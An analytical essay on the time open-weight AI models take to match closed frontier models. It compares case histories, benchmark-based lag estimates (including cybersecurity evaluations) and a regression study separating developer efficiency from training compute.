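OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, on April 6, 2022. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion four and a half months later, on August 22. Both models start from random noise and remove it step by step, but Stable Diffusion does most of this work on a compressed version of the image. A 512-by-512-pixel image has 786,432 colour values, while the compressed version has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Stable Diffusion's final training took about 150,000 GPU-hours.

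German researchers published the main method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, so it wasn't copied from OpenAI's model. Stable Diffusion was also somewhat worse than DALL·E 2 at following instructions. When Stanford researchers compared 26 image models in 2023, people rated DALL·E 2 the best at matching the description.

OpenAI disclosed much less about the image generator it added to GPT-4o on March 25, 2025. It said the model produced images in much the same way as text but published no training method. Six months later, Tencent released the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0, which soon took first place in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Votes on single pictures are a limited test and may not reveal how poorly a model follows long or precise instructions.

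Open video models took longer. OpenAI previewed Sora on February 15, 2024, with clips of up to a minute. It named the general type of architecture, which one of Sora's lead researchers had helped to invent and publish before he joined OpenAI. Early open imitations were much worse. The first serious open competitor was Tencent's HunyuanVideo, released on December 3, six days before OpenAI let the public use Sora. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025 and reported that it scored higher than Sora on a standard benchmark. But both open models were designed for clips of about five seconds, while Sora's public version could produce clips of 20 seconds.

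Open video models can also fall behind when a developer stops releasing its weights. Google's Veo 3 added synchronized sound in May 2025. Alibaba, which had released the weights of earlier Wan models, added the same feature in Wan 2.5 that September but did not release the weights. Doing so could have closed the gap between open and closed models on this feature within four months.

OpenAI demonstrated natural spoken conversation with GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That September, the French lab Kyutai released the weights of Moshi, which could listen and talk at the same time. Moshi replied just as quickly but knew far less, because Kyutai had built it on a small language model. Open models therefore took four months to match GPT-4o's reply speed, and much longer to match it in useful conversation.

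### The cases compared

| System | What its developer disclosed at first | Compute | Time to an open equivalent | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Full method | Facebook's version: about 2,000 GPUs | 6.5 months | Unknown |
| AlphaZero (chess), December 2017 | Nearly full method | 5,000 chips to generate games | 17 months | Probably none |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Detailed method | About 400,000 chip-hours | No well-known full equivalent | DI-star's released agent played one race of three |
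| GPT-3, May 2020 | Architecture and settings | 3.1 × 10²³ operations; LLaMA needed a quarter | 23 months (OPT-175B) or 33 (LLaMA) | OPT-175B clearly worse; LLaMA better on most tests |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Outline in a talk | OpenFold: about 50,000 GPU-hours | 5.5 months (RoseTTAFold) or 24 (OpenFold) | RoseTTAFold less accurate; OpenFold about equal |
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Method | Stable Diffusion: 150,000 GPU-hours | 4.5 months | Worse at following descriptions |
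| Sora, February 2024 | Outline | Not disclosed | 10 to 12 months | Shorter clips |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Detailed method | Boltz-1 needed about a quarter as much | 4 to 6 months | Weaker on antibodies |
| GPT-4o speech, May 2024 | Very little | Not disclosed | 4 months (Moshi) | Much less knowledgeable |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Very little | Not disclosed | 6 months | Small, judging by users' votes |

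The developers that disclosed most did not lose their lead fastest. Of the systems in the table that open teams matched, GPT-3 kept its lead longest, although OpenAI had published a long paper about it. GPT-4o's image generator kept its lead for six months with almost no disclosure, and o1's reasoning method for about four. Secrecy may still have helped, because companies were spending far more on open models in 2025 than in 2020, so the later systems would probably have been matched faster whatever their developers disclosed.

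Cost and the state of public research seem to explain the differences better. Stable Diffusion was cheap to train and its main method already existed. In 2020 few organisations could afford a model like GPT-3, and none of them planned to publish one.

### The cases that are missing

Famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose closed labs make 20 striking advances and open teams replicate 12 of them. If people remember 90% of the replicated advances but only 30% of the others, a collection of well-known cases will contain about 11 successes and two failures. The success rate will look like 82% instead of 60%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is plausible, since successful open models usually attract more users and headlines than abandoned attempts. The bias can also run the other way, because people rarely write about the small tricks that every lab copies within weeks.

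A more serious problem is that most of these systems came with papers that today's leading labs would not publish. In every case Cottier studied, the developers had published details of the training process, the architecture and the settings. He estimated that publishing all the settings saved a team about 8% of the compute it needed to replicate a model like GPT-3. He also estimated that a lack of open training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer group with less experience, by about two months.

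Those effects are small, but each estimate is for one missing item when nearly everything else was public. A team that lacked all of the settings, code, data recipe and architecture might lose much more time than the separate delays added together, because it couldn't tell which of its guesses was wrong. The OPT-175B team had most of this information and still got a worse result.

A fairer test would start by listing advances whose methods stayed secret, before anyone knew which ones open teams would match. The list would include o1 and the GPT-4o image generator, both of which open teams matched within about six months. It would also include a system from Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery. In February 2026 the company reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drugs bind to proteins, but it did not publish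 the method. Academic groups know roughly what the system can do and have good open models to start from, so the time they take to match it will be much better evidence about secrecy than AlphaFold 2 is.

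## How far behind open-weight models are when measured

The case histories cover the lag for one ability at a time. Several organisations have measured it more broadly by placing open and closed models on a common scale and timing how much later open models reach each level. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months.

### Turning scores into a lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the day the public could first use a closed model with at least the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. By this measure, several leading open-weight releases since May 2024 were roughly two to six months behind.

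| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in an open model's score can greatly change its lag. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's scale and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level in June, and Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's 84 days later. Somewhere between 323 and 337, one more point would have shortened Ergo's lag by up to 84 days.

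The lag also keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, had reached 93 days by December 3. The average lag over time is therefore higher than the lag at release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no open-weight model beat K3 in between, the lag grew from 95 days to about 195 and averaged about 145, or nearly five months.

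### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI measures the lag using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

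The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It treated an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The looser rule avoids mistaking noise for a lead, but it also makes an open model tested on few benchmarks more likely to count as level with a better model, because its score is very uncertain.

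Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, had an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. K2.6 was eight months behind if we treat it as about level with GPT-5, or five months behind if we count from when Gemini 3 Pro passed its level. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

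In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones since January 2023 by an average of three months, according to its headline, or 3.5, according to its notes. The later estimate of four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the October estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI calculated it differently, by measuring the distance between the open and closed trends at each score level.

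The gap also varied widely around the earlier average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The score gap has also narrowed since May 2026. According to Mozilla, it was 5 ECI points on September 1, a few weeks after Kimi K3's weights came out.

### Measuring by the length of tasks

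METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months.

If the task length for closed models doubles every *T* months, an open model that is *L* months behind handles tasks that are shorter by a factor of

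2^(*L*/*T*)

Mozilla's figures are a lag of *L* = 4.4 months and a doubling time of *T* = 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as open ones can. Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would handle tasks of about 7 hours.

Mozilla also found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is uncertain because it relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and because a few strong or weak open models could change the trend considerably.

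### SemiAnalysis's three periods

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the years since 2022 into three periods and uses different tests for each. It does this because developers design each benchmark to separate the models of its time, and the benchmark stops being useful once most models do well on it. For each period, the report sets the best result to 100, scales the others to match, and averages the tests with equal weight. It then measures how long open models took to match an early closed model from that period.

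| Period | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

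The 17 months start in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The last column is the time taken divided by the average time between releases.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. But closed labs also sped up their releases, and open models stayed two to three releases behind throughout. Counting releases gives only a rough comparison, since a new release isn't always a real advance. Still, the pattern is consistent with closed labs keeping their lead while both sides work faster.

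The halving also depends on the choice of models. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent period with Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests, because experts considered Opus 4.5 the first reliable agent. The first open model to match GPT-5.2, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did so after six months. If the period had started with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

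The figure for the first period is probably too high. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, far above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so a weaker open model may have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. In Epoch AI's data, Mixtral 8x22B was already slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

The choice matters even more in the reasoning period. The original R1 was 12.1 points behind on the SemiAnalysis composite, so Cloutier and colleagues counted the updated version from May 2025 as the match instead. Raschka counts the original R1 as a match after 130 days. With his figure, the three catch-up times would be about 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, and would no longer halve steadily.

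SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release, so those results don't depend on developers' claims. But the team chose the tests partly by "personal taste", and the composite scores for the first and last periods each combine only four tests. The four agent tests cover work in a computer terminal, web research, banking tasks and software engineering. The team chose newer tests to limit memorisation, but a lab can still build training environments that resemble them.

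Open models now seem to match a new kind of closed model sooner than they did in 2023. But three periods with disputable start and end points aren't enough evidence that the delay is halving.

### Private tests find a longer lag

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, while the owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions back.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, covers eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open models were about eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones.

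The analysis sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. R1, for example, crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had crossed 130 days earlier, so each counts as a lag of about 4.3 months. Many benchmarks lacked results for some important models, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which comparisons were fair, and the human analysts overruled it in several cases. About 110 comparisons remained.

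In both sets of tests, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has been longer since. The two sets share no benchmarks, which makes the pattern more believable.

Some of the extra lag on private tests may come from how people ran them. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model. A faulty copy can score slightly worse without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores. And if testers run many more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck.

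METR's tests are among the eight private benchmarks. A reader commenting on the analysis pointed out that METR last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, when Kimi K2 reached a task length of 58 minutes. That was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about nine months earlier. METR used an older version of its method for this test, but the result is a reason to be cautious about Mozilla's 4.4-month figure.

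#### CAISI's evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs open-weight models on its own cloud servers to avoid faulty copies, and checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

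CAISI combines its tests with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has ability *θ*ᵢ, task *j* has difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, so solving a hard task raises a model's score more than solving one that every model can solve. It then scales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

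The size of the lead varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

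CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in a different programming language. CAISI chose all its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June. Zhipu said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It was about 4 points behind the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, but 18 points behind on PortBench. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. SemiAnalysis matched the same two models using different tests, which makes six months one of the better-supported estimates of the gap.

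Training on familiar questions may not fully explain the difference between public and private test results. Porting a program and solving an abstract puzzle may also be harder, or less like the tasks that open teams train on. In that case, the private results reflect a real weakness in open models. Either way, private test results are a better guide to unfamiliar work than scores on well-known benchmarks.

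Epoch AI's furniture test fits this explanation because it measures visual and spatial reasoning, which gets less attention from developers than mathematics or programming. Models had to interpret 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture. *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind closed ones.

### Cybersecurity

Government institutes closely track how well AI models can hack, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

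The lower figure comes from the short tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher one comes from the simulated attacks. One requires a model to take 32 steps to break into a company's network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Open models may therefore have more trouble with long jobs than with individual skills, although AISI had fewer simulated attacks than short tasks to compare. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

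Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. In October, the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a large gap between K3 and the best models, but doesn't estimate it in months. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Another test asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

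Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was much closer to the frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared it with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated attacks and found similar performance. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. The new simulations test attacks on whole networks, so they don't show whether open models can now gain full control through browser flaws, which in the summer of 2026 could have looked like an ability that open teams were unable to replicate.

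K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's general index. The same model can therefore be two months behind overall but five months behind in a field where closed labs have recently made large advances.

### Why the answers differ

| Measurement | Models or period covered | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Selected releases, 2024–2026 | General index, at release | 2–6 months |
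| Epoch AI | January 2023–October 2025 | ECI, average | 3–3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | ECI, average | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Trend, published September 2026 | METR task length | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent period | Four agent tests | 4.8–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Mid-2026 estimate | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
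| *How far behind are open models* | Mid-2026 estimate | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine tests in four fields | 6 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Some of these differences come from how each source calculates the gap, and Llama 3.1 405B is an extreme example. Epoch AI treated it as level with the best closed model of its day, and Raschka puts it 71 days behind. For Cloutier and colleagues, it was the model that caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months. Raschka's method measures how recently closed models had reached Llama's level, while SemiAnalysis measures how long one particular closed model stayed ahead.

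An average also hides where open models are strongest or weakest. Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal. OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. K3 ranked first when developers voted on website code. But Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a test of professional knowledge work. If those points work like chess ratings, Fable's answer would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

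The choice of test can even change which model comes out ahead. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on some very long inputs. But Gemini scored 89% and V4-Pro scored 41% on a test listed by Mozilla, in which models must find several facts in a million tokens of text.

#### Why SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable

Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They say that Anthropic has built better products around its model, including its coding agent Claude Code, and that benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work. A lab can raise its score on a public test by building many training environments that closely resemble it.

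A company could put K3 into a better product without learning any of Anthropic's training secrets. But the model itself may also be weaker than benchmarks suggest, if it does well on the tested tasks and worse on the variety of problems that come up in an ordinary week. One firm's preference can't show whether the difference lies in the product or the model. A fairer comparison would give both models the same tools and the same real jobs, and hide from the judges which model did the work.

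*How far behind are open models* suggests that the lag is probably even longer on real work than on private tests, because closed labs have more business customers and more varied data, and may care less about benchmark scores. The analysts call this speculation, and the SemiAnalysis anecdote supports it only mildly.

#### Is the lag growing?

The measurements also differ on whether the lag is shrinking. SemiAnalysis finds that open models caught up faster in each period, and AISI found a shorter cybersecurity lag in 2026 than in 2025, though in December it said the lag had "broadly held" since July. The LessWrong analysis finds a longer lag since R1, and Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly.

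Much of the disagreement about the trend comes from the choice of starting point. The lag is likely to appear to grow if measured from January 2025, because R1 arrived unusually soon after o1-preview. Starting with GPT-3.5 Turbo is likely to show the lag shrinking, because few companies were trying to build strong open-weight models in early 2023. In 2026, the lags measured on public and private tests differ by about four months, which is more than most of the reported changes since 2025. This evidence is too weak to say with much confidence whether the lag is growing.

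### What a lag leaves out

All these measurements count from the day a closed model becomes available, but its developer may have finished it months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider a case in which Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. Since the delay was longer for GPT-4, they argue that longer safety testing doesn't explain why open models now catch up faster.

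That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it doesn't establish how large the lag is. If a closed lab waits 114 days to release a model and an open team waits 14, the real gap between their finish dates is 100 days longer than the measured lag. Open teams sometimes wait too. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These calculations also leave out models that closed labs never release.

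Measuring a lag also doesn't show what caused it. Amazon and Moonshot released open-weight models within a month of each other, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the same secrets from both. Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, while Moonshot ran short of computing power in July. Yet Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Those secrets can't easily explain the difference, and neither can computing power alone. Moonshot's team may have had more experience with frontier models, better training data or more help from distillation.

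The threshold method is also limited because it measures a gap only after an open model catches up. The LessWrong analysts leave out unfinished gaps so that they can compare today's lag fairly with earlier ones, for which every gap they count has closed. But if a permanent secret gave closed labs an ability that open teams never matched, that gap would never raise the average.

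## Statistical estimates of secret methods against computing power

Comparing only Amazon and Moonshot can't separate the effects of secret methods, data and computing power. A regression on hundreds of models is more likely to separate them, because it can compare models of different sizes from one developer and models of similar size from different developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran such a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They define "secret sauce" as whatever makes a developer's models consistently better than their training compute would predict.

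### How the regression works

The study measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and corrects the scores for lucky guesses. If *y* is the corrected score as a fraction, the odds are *y*/(1 − *y*). The regression predicts the natural logarithm of the odds, because a score can't go above 100% but the log-odds can rise without limit:

ln(*y*ᵢ/(1 − *y*ᵢ)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *ν*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢ

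Here *c*ᵢ is the training compute of model *i*, and *β* is the amount that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds. The constant *β*₀ sets the starting level. The period effect *δ*ₜ is the same for every model released in period *t* and captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect *ν*ⱼ, the "secret sauce", is the same for every model from developer *j*. The last term, *ε*ᵢ, is the remainder specific to each model, such as special tuning or luck.

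The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 60% has odds of 1.5. Ten times the compute would raise its odds to 3.3 and its score to about 77%.

Better methods act like extra compute in this equation. If a developer gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as others do, its model's log-odds rise by 0.79 × log₁₀ 2.3, or 0.285. That would raise a score of 60% to about 67% (odds of 1.5 to 2.0). In the regression, DeepSeek has this 2.3-fold advantage over small developers, which is close to the 2.5-fold gain over Kimi K2 that *Kimi K3* reports.

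### What the regression found

Mertens and colleagues calculated that compute accounts for 32% of the variation in performance across 809 models. They measured how much each factor improves the regression's fit, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Developer effects account for 14–18% in the study's summary, and for up to 34% in one of the smaller samples. Nearly half of the variation across all 809 models is specific to the individual model. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

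Shared progress cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

The formula 10^(*ν*/*β*) converts any developer effect into a compute factor. The table applies it to the effects in the study's appendix, which are measured relative to a group of small developers.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
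| NVIDIA | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The three largest effects belong to companies that published the weights of their best-known models in this period. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose secrets matter most here, the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A rough 95% range for OpenAI is from one-fifth to about 550 times the efficiency of the small developers. The study gives good evidence that some developers are more efficient than others, but very little evidence about whether closed labs are among the more efficient ones.

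### How much compute explains at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This estimate comes from using the study's equation to break down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5.

Such a share depends on where one starts counting compute. Starting from 10¹⁸ operations reproduces both published figures, but starting from 10²¹ would give 62% and 84%. The change from one model to the other doesn't depend on the starting point, which cancels out. The first column of results below shows the published breakdown of that change.

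| Source of the gain in log-odds | Published | With coefficients for large models only | With a tenth of the compute for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the published version, the roughly 5,000-fold growth in compute more than accounts for the whole gain. OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds only 0.3, equivalent to using about 2.2 times as much compute.

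The second column uses coefficients that Mertens and colleagues estimated from the 61 larger models by major developers, which are closer to the frontier than most of the sample. For these models, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. Compute then accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta is equivalent to about 31 times the compute, instead of 2.2 times. Sixty-one models are too few to establish that the advantage was this large, but the 80–90% figure does depend on treating small and large models alike.

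#### Guessing the compute of closed models

The study calculates compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Closed labs publish neither number, so the study uses outside estimates. Any error in those estimates directly affects the measured efficiency. If a lab used a tenth of the estimated compute, it was ten times as efficient as it appears.

The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, looks much too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of 386,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a typical rate for training, together they would have needed about 300 days to do that many operations. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, had far fewer chips for most of 2024, and also used its chips to run ChatGPT.

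The last column of the table shows what happens if the true figure was a tenth as large and the coefficients stay the same. Compute still accounts for 84% of the total gain. GPT-4.5 also looks less inefficient for its size, so part of its large negative model effect may come from an inflated compute estimate. Compute remains the largest factor in all three versions, but the amount left for better methods to explain varies.

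### What a developer effect contains

A developer effect in the regression measures efficiency, but it doesn't show whether the cause is secret. Microsoft's best-known models in these years were the Phi family, which it trained largely on artificial text written to resemble textbooks. Microsoft described the approach in papers, so other companies could have copied it, but many preferred to build larger models for more general use. Because a lasting difference in efficiency can come from different goals, it is weak evidence for the study's suggestion that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

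Distillation also counts as secret sauce, because the formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B, one of the most efficient models in the study, by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the original's outputs. The study counts only about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations for Minitron.

Data may be the largest component. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with many combinations of public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better architecture and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. No run used more than 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han think data quality might matter less for larger models, which can learn from both mediocre and good text. Millidge (2025), in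 *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, extends the argument to reinforcement learning, which he thinks began to work partly because better data had produced models good enough to earn some reward.

If developer effects mostly reflect data, the regression also combines secret methods, such as a way of filtering text, with assets that a rival can't copy, such as licensed text.

Another problem is that the comparison group probably makes the major developers' advantages look smaller than they are. Most of the 809 models come from small developers, and many are fine-tuned versions of someone else's base model. The study assigns such a model the base model's training compute, so if a small firm fine-tunes a Qwen model, Alibaba's efficient pre-training makes the small firm look efficient too.

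### Advantages that come and go

A developer effect is an average over the whole period, so it is poorly suited to detecting the kind of lead the case histories describe. Suppose a lab has a method that makes it ten times as efficient as everyone else, and rivals copy it after six months. If the lab releases models evenly over the 30 months of data, its average advantage is 10^(6/30), or a factor of about 1.6. Most of the secret's effect ends up in the terms for individual models, where it looks the same as luck. Mertens and colleagues mention such changing advantages as a possible part of those terms, but had too few models per developer to estimate them.

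The regression can also count gains from improving methods as gains from compute. If a closed lab's compute grows and its secret methods improve every year, its later models are both larger and better for their size. The period effects remove only the progress that all developers share, so the lab's extra progress, which rises along with its compute, is hard to separate from the effect of compute.

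Older estimates of how quickly AI methods improve have a related problem. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews these estimates and admits that one of his own papers wrongly assumed that all labs had equally good methods and data at any given time. According to a critic, the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. The developer effects in the newer regression partly address this, but they only account for differences between labs that stay constant over time.

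#### Post-training is mostly missing

The data end in March 2025, when few developers had done large-scale reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while reasoning. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The o1 method is the clearest recent example of an important secret at a closed lab, so the main results leave out the most useful case for this question.

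Including it would require a different way of counting. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the operations in three steps for each token that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Generating the token takes about 2*N* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters. An earlier copy of the model then evaluates the token, which takes another 2*N*, and the training update takes 6*N*. The total is 10*N*, compared with 6*N* for a token of pre-training text.

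R1-Zero shows that pre-training compute can be a poor predictor of a model's performance. Its AIME score rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning, and a regression on pre-training compute would attribute that whole rise to the developer or the model. The reinforcement learning took about 2 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the compute for pre-training, if the 5.3 million answers in its training averaged 10,000 tokens (an illustrative figure) and each token used 37 billion parameters. Later reasoning models used much more reinforcement learning, and leaving out that compute would make their developers look more efficient than they were.

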